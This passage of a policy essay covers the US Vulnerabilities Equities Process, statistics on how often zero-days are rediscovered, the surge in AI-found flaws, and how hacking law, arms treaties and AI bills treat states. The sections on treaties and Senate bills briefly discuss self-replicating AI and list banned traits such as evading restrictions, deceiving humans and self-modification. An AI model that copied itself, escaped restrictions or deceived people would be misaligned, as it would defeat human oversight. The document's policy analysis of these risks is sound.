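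The charter's criteria include how likely others are to learn of a vulnerability, which covers leaks. But the board would have had to rely mainly on the NSA to estimate the risk of a leak from the agency's own files. In 2012 the NSA did not know that Nghia Pho and Harold Martin were taking secrets home, so even an honest estimate would have been too low.

### Critics of the process

Some critics think the process is too weak and too easy to change. Five days after WannaCry began, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written a review board into law, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security. Congress did not pass it, and the reporting requirement remains the only part of the process in statute. In 2016, two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, had proposed a more modest reform through an executive order that would formalize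 the process and move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security.

In *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), Andi Wilson of New America's Open Technology Institute, which had campaigned for reform, welcomed the charter's publication. But the government can still change the charter. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has written about the process for years, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration making retention the default. Officials would have to inform the intelligence committees of a significant change but would not need their consent.

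A statute would prevent that kind of quiet reversal, and could also end the exemption for confidential purchases. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, cites WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of the risks in the government's use of intrusion tools. However, a law that kept the present board and considerations would probably lead to much the same decisions, and its main benefit would be that outsiders could find out what they were.

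David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked for the British agency GCHQ, argued that the process was broken and harmed intelligence work. They made this case in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, published five days after the Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016.

Disclosing a vulnerability could expose an agency's past use of it. Suppose the NSA has used a vulnerability against a foreign ministry that records its network traffic. When the software's maker releases a patch, the ministry's analysts study it, learn what an attack on the flaw looks like, and search their recordings. They may find a break-in from three years earlier, along with the server it came from, and use that to identify other operations. The NSA would then lose operations that no longer depended on the flaw.

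This is a serious drawback, and the charter accounts for it by having reviewers consider whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods. It is a better reason to give intelligence agencies a say than to let them decide alone. Some of the former officials who described EternalBlue had worried about keeping it, so the NSA's own staff were also divided over the choice between spying and defence.

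Supporters of retention also point to the targets it helps agencies reach. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Joyce on the need to pursue "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed. This argument for keeping a particular flaw depends partly on how soon others would find it, which AI has begun to change.

### Vulnerabilities found by AI

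The process relies on zero-days being scarce enough for officials to discuss them one at a time. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could secure their software. By early September, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the programme had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities in 392 open-source projects. That is 59 times as many as the US government disclosed through its process in fiscal 2023, though Glasswing's may be less serious on average.

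Other software has had a similar increase. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In July Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly release. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has proposed a special role for AI companies because they may find flaws faster than its existing procedures can handle (*Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*).

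A board that meets monthly could not debate thousands of vulnerabilities. If the NSA used AI to find 2,400 a year, members would have to consider 200 at each meeting. They could disclose most automatically and discuss only the few that an agency wanted to keep, which would suit a policy that already favours disclosure. They could also approve whole categories for retention, but then the review would mean very little.

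AI also weakens the link between disclosure and protection. Of the 2,300 flaws that Project Glasswing had disclosed, only 421 were known to be patched. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who cannot suddenly handle dozens of reports. Patching quickly can also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase that suggested the rush to patch was breaking systems. So a board that chooses disclosure can no longer assume that a patch will follow within weeks. That is a reason to help with repairs but a poor reason to keep a flaw secret, since a maker won't fix a flaw it does not know about.

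On 21 September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) called for the United States to move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, arguing that the large number of AI-discovered flaws requires changes in how the government retains vulnerabilities for offensive operations. Daniel was the White House official responsible for reviving the process in 2014, so his support for replacing it carries some weight.

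Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, told the Treasury to set up a clearing house for AI-discovered vulnerabilities alongside the existing disclosure process. The Treasury was to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearing house is supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that reported ones are real, and help distribute patches in order of urgency.

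The clearing house, named Gold Eagle, was already operating when the government launched it on 14 July, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It removes duplicate reports, which matters when several companies run similar models on the same code. Gold Eagle passes vulnerabilities to software makers through a system that CISA already used for ordinary reports, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything.

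At the launch, the administration had not said who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive reports, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, Wiley Rein had named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) as the programme's managers. The experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organizations decide what to patch first.

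A collection of confirmed but unpatched vulnerabilities would be extremely valuable to a thief and also useful to the NSA, whose parent department helps manage Gold Eagle. The executive order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it leaves open whether the NSA may use a flaw that a company has reported and the maker is still patching. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* argues that the programme will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. A published rule against such use would probably help build that trust.

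The order also invites AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their hacking ability. If the agency found a zero-day with such a model, the charter would presumably apply, because the government would have discovered the flaw itself. But the order allows for confidentiality and limits on use, and it is unclear whether those terms could bring the flaw under the charter's exemption for confidentiality agreements.

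### The dispute over cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. It also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

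On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA has both defensive and offensive reasons for its request. It protects the government's secret communications, and publishing an attack before a replacement is ready could expose them. It also breaks other countries' codes, so it would benefit from knowing about a weakness that nobody else had found. The public reports do not show which reason mattered more.

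The 2010 policy had a special rule for cryptography. Government agencies and their contractors had to report any vulnerability they found in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to the NSA, which would take responsibility for it and submit it for review. The rule did not cover a company that found such a vulnerability in its own research, and the charter gives the board no authority to stop the company from publishing it.

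A weakness in an encryption method does not fit the usual choice between telling the maker and staying silent. Thousands of products may use the same method, and there may be no single company that can repair them all. Many methods are American government standards issued by an agency of the Commerce Department, so to disclose a flaw, one part of the government would have to tell another that its standard was unsafe. Replacing the standard everywhere could take years.

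The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would delay their own findings but would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from making the same ones.

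## The risk of keeping a vulnerability secret, in numbers

### "Nobody but us"

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a vulnerability that it believes only the United States can exploit. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. He argued that the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw patched, since hardly anyone else could use it.

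EternalBlue did not meet that standard. It ran on ordinary computers, so other people could use it as soon as they had it. For a tool like this, "nobody but us" describes what others currently know, which can change any day.

Secrecy can fail through rediscovery or leakage. The risk of rediscovery depends mostly on how well hidden the flaw is and how many people are looking. The risk of leakage depends on the agency's staff and networks, and on how often it uses the exploit where a target could capture it. If an exploit needs supercomputers to run, as in Hayden's example, there is some protection even against leakage, because a thief with the code would still need the machines. After WannaCry, Hayden said he could not defend an agency having powerful tools if it failed to protect them.

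### RAND's collection of real exploits

To measure rediscovery, researchers need a list of secret vulnerabilities, which the people who have one rarely share. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, got access to such a list. Its report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private research group, which it calls BUSBY to hide the group's identity. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's.

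Ablon and Bogart found that about 40% of the flaws behind these exploits had become public over the 14 years. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from BUSBY's discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

The study's yearly rate of 5.76% is inconsistent with its average life of 6.9 years, because if flaws became public at that steady rate, the average life would be about 17 years. The two figures probably cover different sets of flaws. The yearly rate is a share of the whole stock, which included flaws in abandoned products, flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and flaws whose status BUSBY was unsure of. The average life comes from 127 exploits with known dates, whose flaws were either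 still secret or had been exposed by outsiders. Outsiders exposed 26 of those 127 in the first year, and the study's survival table puts the share exposed within five years at half. That works out at roughly 13.5% a year, more than twice the 5.76% rate. For a flaw in software that its maker still maintains, such as Windows, 13.5% is the better guide.

This rate leaves out the discoveries that matter most, those that foreign agencies or criminals kept secret. RAND had no list of what these groups held, so it counted a flaw as found only when it became public. If a Chinese group had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the study would have recorded the flaw as still secret. An error in the other direction comes from the 20 to 30 exploits that BUSBY held back as too sensitive to share. Those were probably still working, so leaving them out makes the collection look shorter-lived than it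 was.

Ablon and Bogart also looked for signs that a flaw would last. They compared types of programming mistake, operating systems, open and closed source code, and methods of attack, and found no statistically significant difference in how long flaws lasted. The survival analysis included only 63 exposed flaws, so they could have missed a real difference. For now, a review board that must estimate how likely others are to find a flaw has no proven feature to base its estimate on.

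Lifespan did vary with a flaw's origin. BUSBY had bought nine flaws from outside researchers, and the seven of those that outsiders later exposed had lasted about 1.4 years on average. The sample is tiny, but it adds to the case against exempting purchased flaws from review.

### Harvard's count of duplicate reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study, instead used public records to count how often two people independently reported the same flaw to a software maker. The data cover 2,679 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. Except in OpenSSL, the study used only flaws rated high or critical. The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws that two or more people reported independently, so one such flaw in ten gives a rate of 10%.

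Overall, 12.7% of the vulnerabilities had a second finder on record. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had one, but OpenSSL's records are poor. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other after it had been in the code for about three years, and OpenSSL credited only one of them.

Many accounts give a higher figure. The version published in July 2017 covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, the computer security news site Naked Security reported at the time. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice. They had also applied their rates to an outside estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250 vulnerabilities. From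 this, Herr and colleagues had suggested in the July abstract that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that claim in the October revision because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it keeps.

Herr and colleagues still thought RAND's rate was too low, and they gave several reasons for the gap. Skilled people had picked RAND's flaws for break-ins, while the Harvard data include any serious flaw reported by a volunteer or a company's own tester. Some of those flaws are easy to find with fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes. The software also differed, since about 60% of RAND's exploits attacked closed products, mostly Microsoft's, while all of Harvard's software was open source, meaning anyone could read the code. Microsoft, Apple and Cisco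 did not provide their records. The closest thing to a Windows figure is just under 8%, from an older count by Andy Ozment based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

The two studies also measured rediscovery over different periods. People stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, so the Harvard study could count a second finder only in the weeks or months between the first report and the patch. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. A retained flaw has no patch, so its chance of rediscovery over a full year could be higher than 12.7%. It could also be lower, if the flaws that two people report within a month are mostly the ones that are easy to find.

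The RAND and Harvard estimates are much closer when RAND's is calculated from its survival data instead of the share of the stock rediscovered each year. RAND's rate is then about 13.5% a year, and Harvard's is 12.7%. Some of that agreement must be luck because the two teams worked so differently, but it makes a rate above 10% more believable than one near 6%.

### Five years of retention

A yearly rate sounds small until it has run for several years. Let *r* be the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw in a year, *l* the chance that it leaks in a year, and *T* the number of years the agency keeps it. To stay exclusive for one year, the flaw has to escape both, and the chance of that is (1 − *r*)(1 − *l*). To stay exclusive for *T* years it has to do this *T* times in a row. The chance that the agency loses its exclusivity at some point is therefore

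1 − ((1 − *r*)(1 − *l*))^*T*

If leaks never happen and RAND's lower rate of 5.7% a year applies, the flaw has a 94.3% chance of staying exclusive for a year. The chance of it staying exclusive for five years is 0.943⁵, or about 75%, so the chance of losing exclusivity within that time is about 25%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, then adds an invented leak rate of 2% a year.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Where it comes from | Lost within 5 years, no leaks | Lost within 5 years, 2% leak rate |
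|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, share of the whole stock | 25% | 33% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 49% | 54% |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, survival data | 52% | 56% |
| 15% | Low end of Harvard's withdrawn estimate | 56% | 60% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 71% | 74% |

EternalBlue lasted more than five years, as far as anyone knows without being rediscovered. Based on the better RAND figure, the chance of that was about 50 percent.

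The 2% is a guess, but a rough check suggests it is not absurd. The NSA and the CIA have each had one publicly known mass theft of hacking tools since 2010, which is two in about 33 agency-years, or about 6% a year for each agency. If a theft typically takes about a fifth of the stock, as the CIA's did, the yearly risk to any single tool is a little over 1%. This calculation leaves out thefts the public hasn't heard about and tools that targets captured.

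The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that the rates stay the same from year to year, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that rediscovery and leakage are independent. In RAND's survival data, outsiders exposed 26 of 127 flaws in the first year but only 10 of the remaining 96 in the second. This drop would be expected if the easy flaws are found early, but the sample is small enough that a constant rate also fits it.

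### What the formula misses

The formula gives the agency's chance of losing its exclusivity, not the public's chance of being attacked. If a Google employee finds the flaw and reports it, the agency loses a tool but everyone else gets a patch. In an estimate they later withdrew, Herr and Schneier guessed that half of rediscovered flaws would be unusable or found by friendly or neutral parties. Using that guess and a 12.7% rate, the chance that a dangerous finder comes first within five years is about 25%, half the figure in the table.

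A hostile finder also has to build an exploit, which took BUSBY's experts a median of 22 days.

The formula is most misleading about leaks, because it treats each flaw separately. Suppose an agency holds 50 vulnerabilities. At 5.7% a year, other people will rediscover about three of them annually, at different times, and software makers can deal with each as it comes up. A 2% leak rate adds an average loss of one more per year, but the agency may lose nothing for decades and then lose most of its collection in a single theft, as working code with instructions. The average is the same, but hospitals would have to be defended against all the stolen flaws at once.

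For the same reason, a board that decides on flaws one at a time cannot easily control leakage. Adding a fifty-first vulnerability to the store hardly changes the chance of a theft, but it makes any theft worse. The board could have good reasons for keeping each flaw and still end up with a collection that it would never have approved as a whole. A limit on the total would help. According to Ablon and Bogart, some buyers of exploits already cap how many they keep for any one system. They also suggest that an agency needs only a few spares per product and could hand over similar ones for patching. But they acknowledge that giving up a spare can expose the exploit the agency wanted to keep, because researchers rush to examine any code where someone has just found a flaw.

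### AI and the lifespan of a zero-day

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching, so their rates are out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) reported that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are found and exploited, and which kinds people find. The change in kinds may matter as much as the change in speed. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits lasted more than nine years, presumably because they relied on mistakes that human readers and the automatic tools of the time kept missing. AI models that read code differently may find those mistakes.

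If AI has pushed the rediscovery rate to 30% a year, a number invented here because neither 2017 study can supply a current one, someone else would find half of all retained flaws within two years and 83% within five. The annual review that the American charter requires would also look slow, because nearly a third of the flaws the board had approved for retention would have a second finder before the board looked at them again. At RAND's rate of 5.7%, about one in 18 would.

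A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for disclosure in two ways. It makes a secret flaw more dangerous to the public, since criminals with AI may find it too and need less time to write the exploit. It also means an agency gives up less by reporting a flaw, because it could have used the flaw for only another year or two instead of seven. Trey Herr drew a similar conclusion from the 2017 figures, telling CyberScoop that with rediscovery so common, the government should keep fewer vulnerabilities or examine them more closely.

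AI could also weaken the case for disclosure. If software makers run the same AI models over their own code, they may find the flaw before any criminal does, and the public gets a patch whether or not the agency discloses it. In that case, the rising rediscovery rate would mostly reflect flaws found by defenders. Disclosure may achieve less than it used to, since an NSA report would join a long queue of AI-found flaws awaiting patches. And if AI helps attackers turn a new patch into an exploit within hours, owners who update slowly could be worse off after disclosure than before it.

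Agencies may also become less willing to disclose the vulnerabilities they hold. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that software makers could use AI to find and fix flaws faster than anyone can turn them into weapons (Ofonagoro 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Police and spies who depend on hacking would then have fewer flaws to exploit, and each remaining zero-day would be worth more to them.

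Whether that happens depends on how many flaws there are to find, and specialists disagreed about this long before AI was used to look for them. Ablon and Bogart cite Bruce Schneier, one of the Harvard researchers, as believing that vulnerabilities are plentiful, and the security specialist Dan Geer as believing they are scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. Patching one does little for the public if they are plentiful, because an attacker can find another. If they are scarce, or if AI makes them scarce by finding most of the rest, every patch brings the software closer to being hard to break into.

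The argument for disclosure seems stronger for products like Windows. Microsoft can issue a patch within weeks, and so many people now search its code that an agency can't count on years of exclusive use. People who would report a flaw will sometimes find it first, but an agency that relies on them puts other people's computers at risk, because it doesn't know who else is searching. The argument is weaker for a small open-source project with two volunteers and a hundred unread reports. Even then, the agency could send a finished patch with its report, which would be a better response to the backlog than keeping the flaw secret.

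## How hacking law, arms treaties and AI bans treat the state

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process concerns which software flaws the NSA may keep secret. The agency's freedom to break into computers at all comes from a single sentence near the end of the main American hacking law. Other laws and treaties leave governments free by other means. The wording determines whether that freedom belongs to the agency alone or extends to its contractors, its allies, or the few countries that developed a weapon first.

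### The exemption in American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to break into a computer and take information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer by sending it a program. Under subsection (f), as printed in govinfo's *Title 18*, the section "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law enforcement agency, including local police, or of "an intelligence agency of the United States". A manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes such activity as "explicitly excluded" from the law.

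The exemption covers only "lawfully authorized" activity, so it does not protect an NSA analyst who breaks into a former spouse's email. It also leaves out the armed forces, contractors and foreign governments. American military hackers rely on a separate statute that affirms the defense secretary's authority to conduct operations in cyberspace.

The act mostly punishes break-ins, not the making of tools. A private American can generally write an exploit and even publish it, as the security company RiskSense did with its reconstruction of EternalBlue three days before WannaCry. The author commits a crime by using the exploit, trying to use it, or conspiring with someone who will. In 2019 Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, pleaded guilty to charges over Kronos, a program for stealing bank passwords that he had written when he was younger and that a partner had sold. Prosecutors could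 charge him because of his agreement with the partner.

The NSA could write EternalBlue without the exemption in subsection (f), but it needed the exemption to use the exploit. An agency has little reason to spend years improving an exploit that it is not allowed to use.

### "Without right" in the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, comes closer to banning the tools themselves. Article 6 requires parties to criminalise the "production, sale, procurement for use, import, distribution" of programs designed mainly to break into or damage computers. The offence applies only if the act is "without right" and is done with the intent that someone use the program to commit such a crime.

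Article 6 of the Budapest Convention does not mention governments, but it criminalizes only acts committed "without right", which lets governments exempt themselves. The convention's explanatory report states that the treaty leaves unaffected "conduct undertaken pursuant to lawful government authority", for example to protect national security, and that a right can come from a contract as well as from legislation or an executive order. Each government therefore decides what its own agencies and suppliers have a right to do. A country could authorize them to stockpile worms and still comply.

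Parties may also opt out of most of Article 6. When the United States ratified the convention in 2006, it opted out of applying the article to programs designed to damage data or disrupt systems. This is consistent with American law, which has no general offence of writing a worm.

### Limits of scope in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts AI systems by purpose rather than by listing exempt agencies. Under Article 2(3), the act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption therefore covers a private company building a targeting system for the French army as well as the army itself.

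The word "exclusively" narrows the AI Act's military exemption considerably. The act covers a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals. It also applies to a military system once a ministry starts using it to sort benefit claims.

The AI Act does not prohibit self-replicating AI. If European lawmakers added it to the Act's list of banned practices, the ban would not cover military and intelligence programmes unless lawmakers also rewrote Article 2. They might not have the power to do that, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

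Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024), a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. A country could choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but not to its armed forces, because "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention.

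For civilian uses, the same article requires countries to apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting for them, but gives countries more latitude in how they deal with other private firms. A welfare office would therefore have firmer duties under the convention than a technology company, while an army would have none.

### Purpose and possession in two arms treaties

In arms treaties, unlike hacking law, states themselves make the promise. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease.) The article also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such germs or toxins "for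 hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

The Biological Weapons Convention has no exemption for states as such. It permits work with biological agents for protective purposes, and a vaccine company can invoke that clause as well as an army can, if national law lets it. The clause still allows governments to do defensive research, which can look very much like the early stages of a weapons programme, since a laboratory testing a vaccine against anthrax needs live anthrax.

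Outsiders can check quantities more easily than a government's motives. A few grams of a biological agent may be enough to test a vaccine, while a tonne is hard to explain. Quantity offers no similar check on software, because an agency that keeps one copy of a replicating AI to test its defences has everything it needs to release it, and one copy can quickly become a thousand. A purpose clause copied into an AI treaty would therefore lose the quantity test, which is the half that others can check most easily, and would depend on what the owner says the system is for. The NSA could have called EternalBlue protective, and given how it used the intelligence it gathered with the exploit, that would have been partly true.

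The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) exempts five states from its ban on making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The ban, in Article II, binds every party except the nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX defines as those that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The five do undertake not to transfer the weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

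A cut-off date works badly for a capability that is already widespread. Governments could see who had tested a nuclear bomb by 1967, because bombs are hard to hide and few countries had them. Air and colleagues showed that existing language models can replicate, so it would be difficult even to list who has replicating AI. If negotiators announced a future date, any government that wanted to qualify for the exemption would have a reason to develop replicating AI before then.

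### Four hard cases

**A contractor builds exploits for an agency.** One such contractor is Trenchant, whose general manager stole its tools. As long as its programmers attack only the company's own phones, the American hacking law hardly applies to them. Their position is less clear if they carry out the break-in for the agency. They would argue that the operation was an activity "of" an intelligence agency, or that they acted under public authority, a defence that American courts allow in some circumstances. The text of subsection (f) does not settle whether its exemption covers them. Under the Budapest Convention, a contract can supply the right, and the EU's wording covers the company outright. The express exemption in the American law is therefore the least certain of the three for contractors, although it sounds the most generous.

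**A company sells to an ally.** Subsection (f) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only American agencies, so it does not protect a firm that sells to another country's intelligence service. In a civil case against NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software to governments, an American appeals court in 2021 rejected the company's argument that it shared its customers' immunity. In December 2024 a federal judge found NSO liable under the Act for attacks on WhatsApp users. Under the Budapest Convention, the seller's own government can usually make the sale lawful by licensing the export. The EU's exemption does not specify whose defence the AI system must serve.

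The arms treaties are much stricter about transfers. Nuclear-weapon states may not give a bomb to anyone, including an ally, and Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids transferring banned agents or weapons to any recipient. The hacking and AI laws described here have no comparable rule for a state's own tools. Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that passed from a surveillance company's customer to criminals, shows why such a rule might be useful.

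When a state-owned laboratory does the work, who the work is for matters more than who owns the laboratory. The US government owns Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, but a contractor runs it, and it is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency. If its staff built a replicating AI and released it only on the laboratory's own machines, they would have the owner's permission to access those machines and would not need an exemption from hacking law. A European laboratory would have to show that its system was exclusively for defence, or rely on the part of Article 2 of the EU AI Act that excludes systems built solely for scientific research. The nuclear treaty would permit nuclear weapons work at a US laboratory but prohibit the same work at a German one.

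None of the exemptions would protect Nghia Pho, the NSA programmer who kept secret files at his house, but most of the prohibitions wouldn't apply to him either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to open a file don't break the hacking law by opening it for an improper reason, and Pho was presumably entitled to open many of his. The offence in Article 6 requires an intent that someone commit a computer crime, and Pho said he took the files home because he wanted a promotion. Prosecutors instead charged him under the law on keeping national defence information.

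That law punishes the employee after the event. It places no duty on the agency to store its tools safely, and neither does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A ban on replicating AI that borrowed the structure of hacking law would have the same gap.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not prevent this kind of loss either. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself before he could be tried. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, they came from a defensive research programme, which the convention allowed even though it gave states no exemption to develop weapons.

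### Red lines that name no one

Proposals to restrict replicating AI are mostly recent, and some address replication more directly than others. The most direct came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their March 2024 statement from Beijing proposes several red lines, including that "no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. Its signatories include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

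This wording restricts systems and does not name anyone who must obey it. Read literally, it covers an NSA model as much as a start-up's. It also requires both approval and assistance. A general who orders the release of a replicating AI could claim to have approved all its later copies, but the release would still break the rule because nobody would have helped to make them.

The scientists' recommended measures are less even-handed than the red line. The scientists want governments to register large models and training runs within their borders, and regulators to stop developers from crossing the red lines. The statement does not discuss who would register a government's own models. It has no legal force, so a treaty based on it would have to answer that question.

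The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organizers launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The call leaves the list of limits open, but its supporting material offers self-replication as one possible example, taken from the Beijing statement. The call would hold "all advanced AI providers" to common thresholds, and it is not obvious that a ministry building a system for its own use is a provider. The suggested examples also include mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons, which are state activities, so the organizers evidently meant some limits to apply to governments. They do not mention self-replicating AI built by states.

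### A draft treaty that binds its parties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The draft is modelled on arms control agreements. Each country that joins promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. The ban therefore applies equally to government and private laboratories.

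The draft agreement restricts replicating AI only indirectly. It mainly limits computing power, by banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring smaller ones, but it also controls research that could bring superintelligence closer. Existing AI applications would remain available, so an intelligence agency might be able to take a model from before the agreement, give it hacking tools and turn it into a replicating AI without a forbidden training run. The research rules might cover this, depending on how the parties applied them.

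The proposal that clearly binds states does not specifically prohibit self-replication, and the two that mention self-replication leave unclear whether they bind states.

### Two bills in the US Senate

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing a system. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. According to the summary site Congress Docket, "advanced" means trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit.

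The bill lists self-replication only as a subject for a report in which the energy secretary would recommend permanent rules to Congress, so it does not itself ban self-replicating AI.

The bill has no exemption for states, but for three reasons it probably would not apply to an intelligence agency that trained a model above the bill's size threshold and ran it only on its own servers. The bill would bind a "person" who develops AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the agency is not obviously a person and has nothing to sell. The ban on untested systems also applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the agency could keep the model for years without deploying it.

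The result would probably be different if a contractor trained the same model and delivered it to the agency, because the contractor is a person, is selling something, and gives up custody of the model on delivery. An agency that wanted to avoid the tests would do better to build the model itself.

The Energy Department could also demand a developer's code and model weights. It would then hold copies of the most capable private models, even if no part of the government had trained one. The bill is meant to provide independent evidence about dangerous systems, which is reasonable, but it would create a new collection for someone to steal. It would also have the programme develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

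A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate. They unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop until the department had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell them.

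The ban also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, explains that no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. This closes the gap in S. 2938 for models that are never released. The traits include the ability to automate AI research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying the system's own functions.

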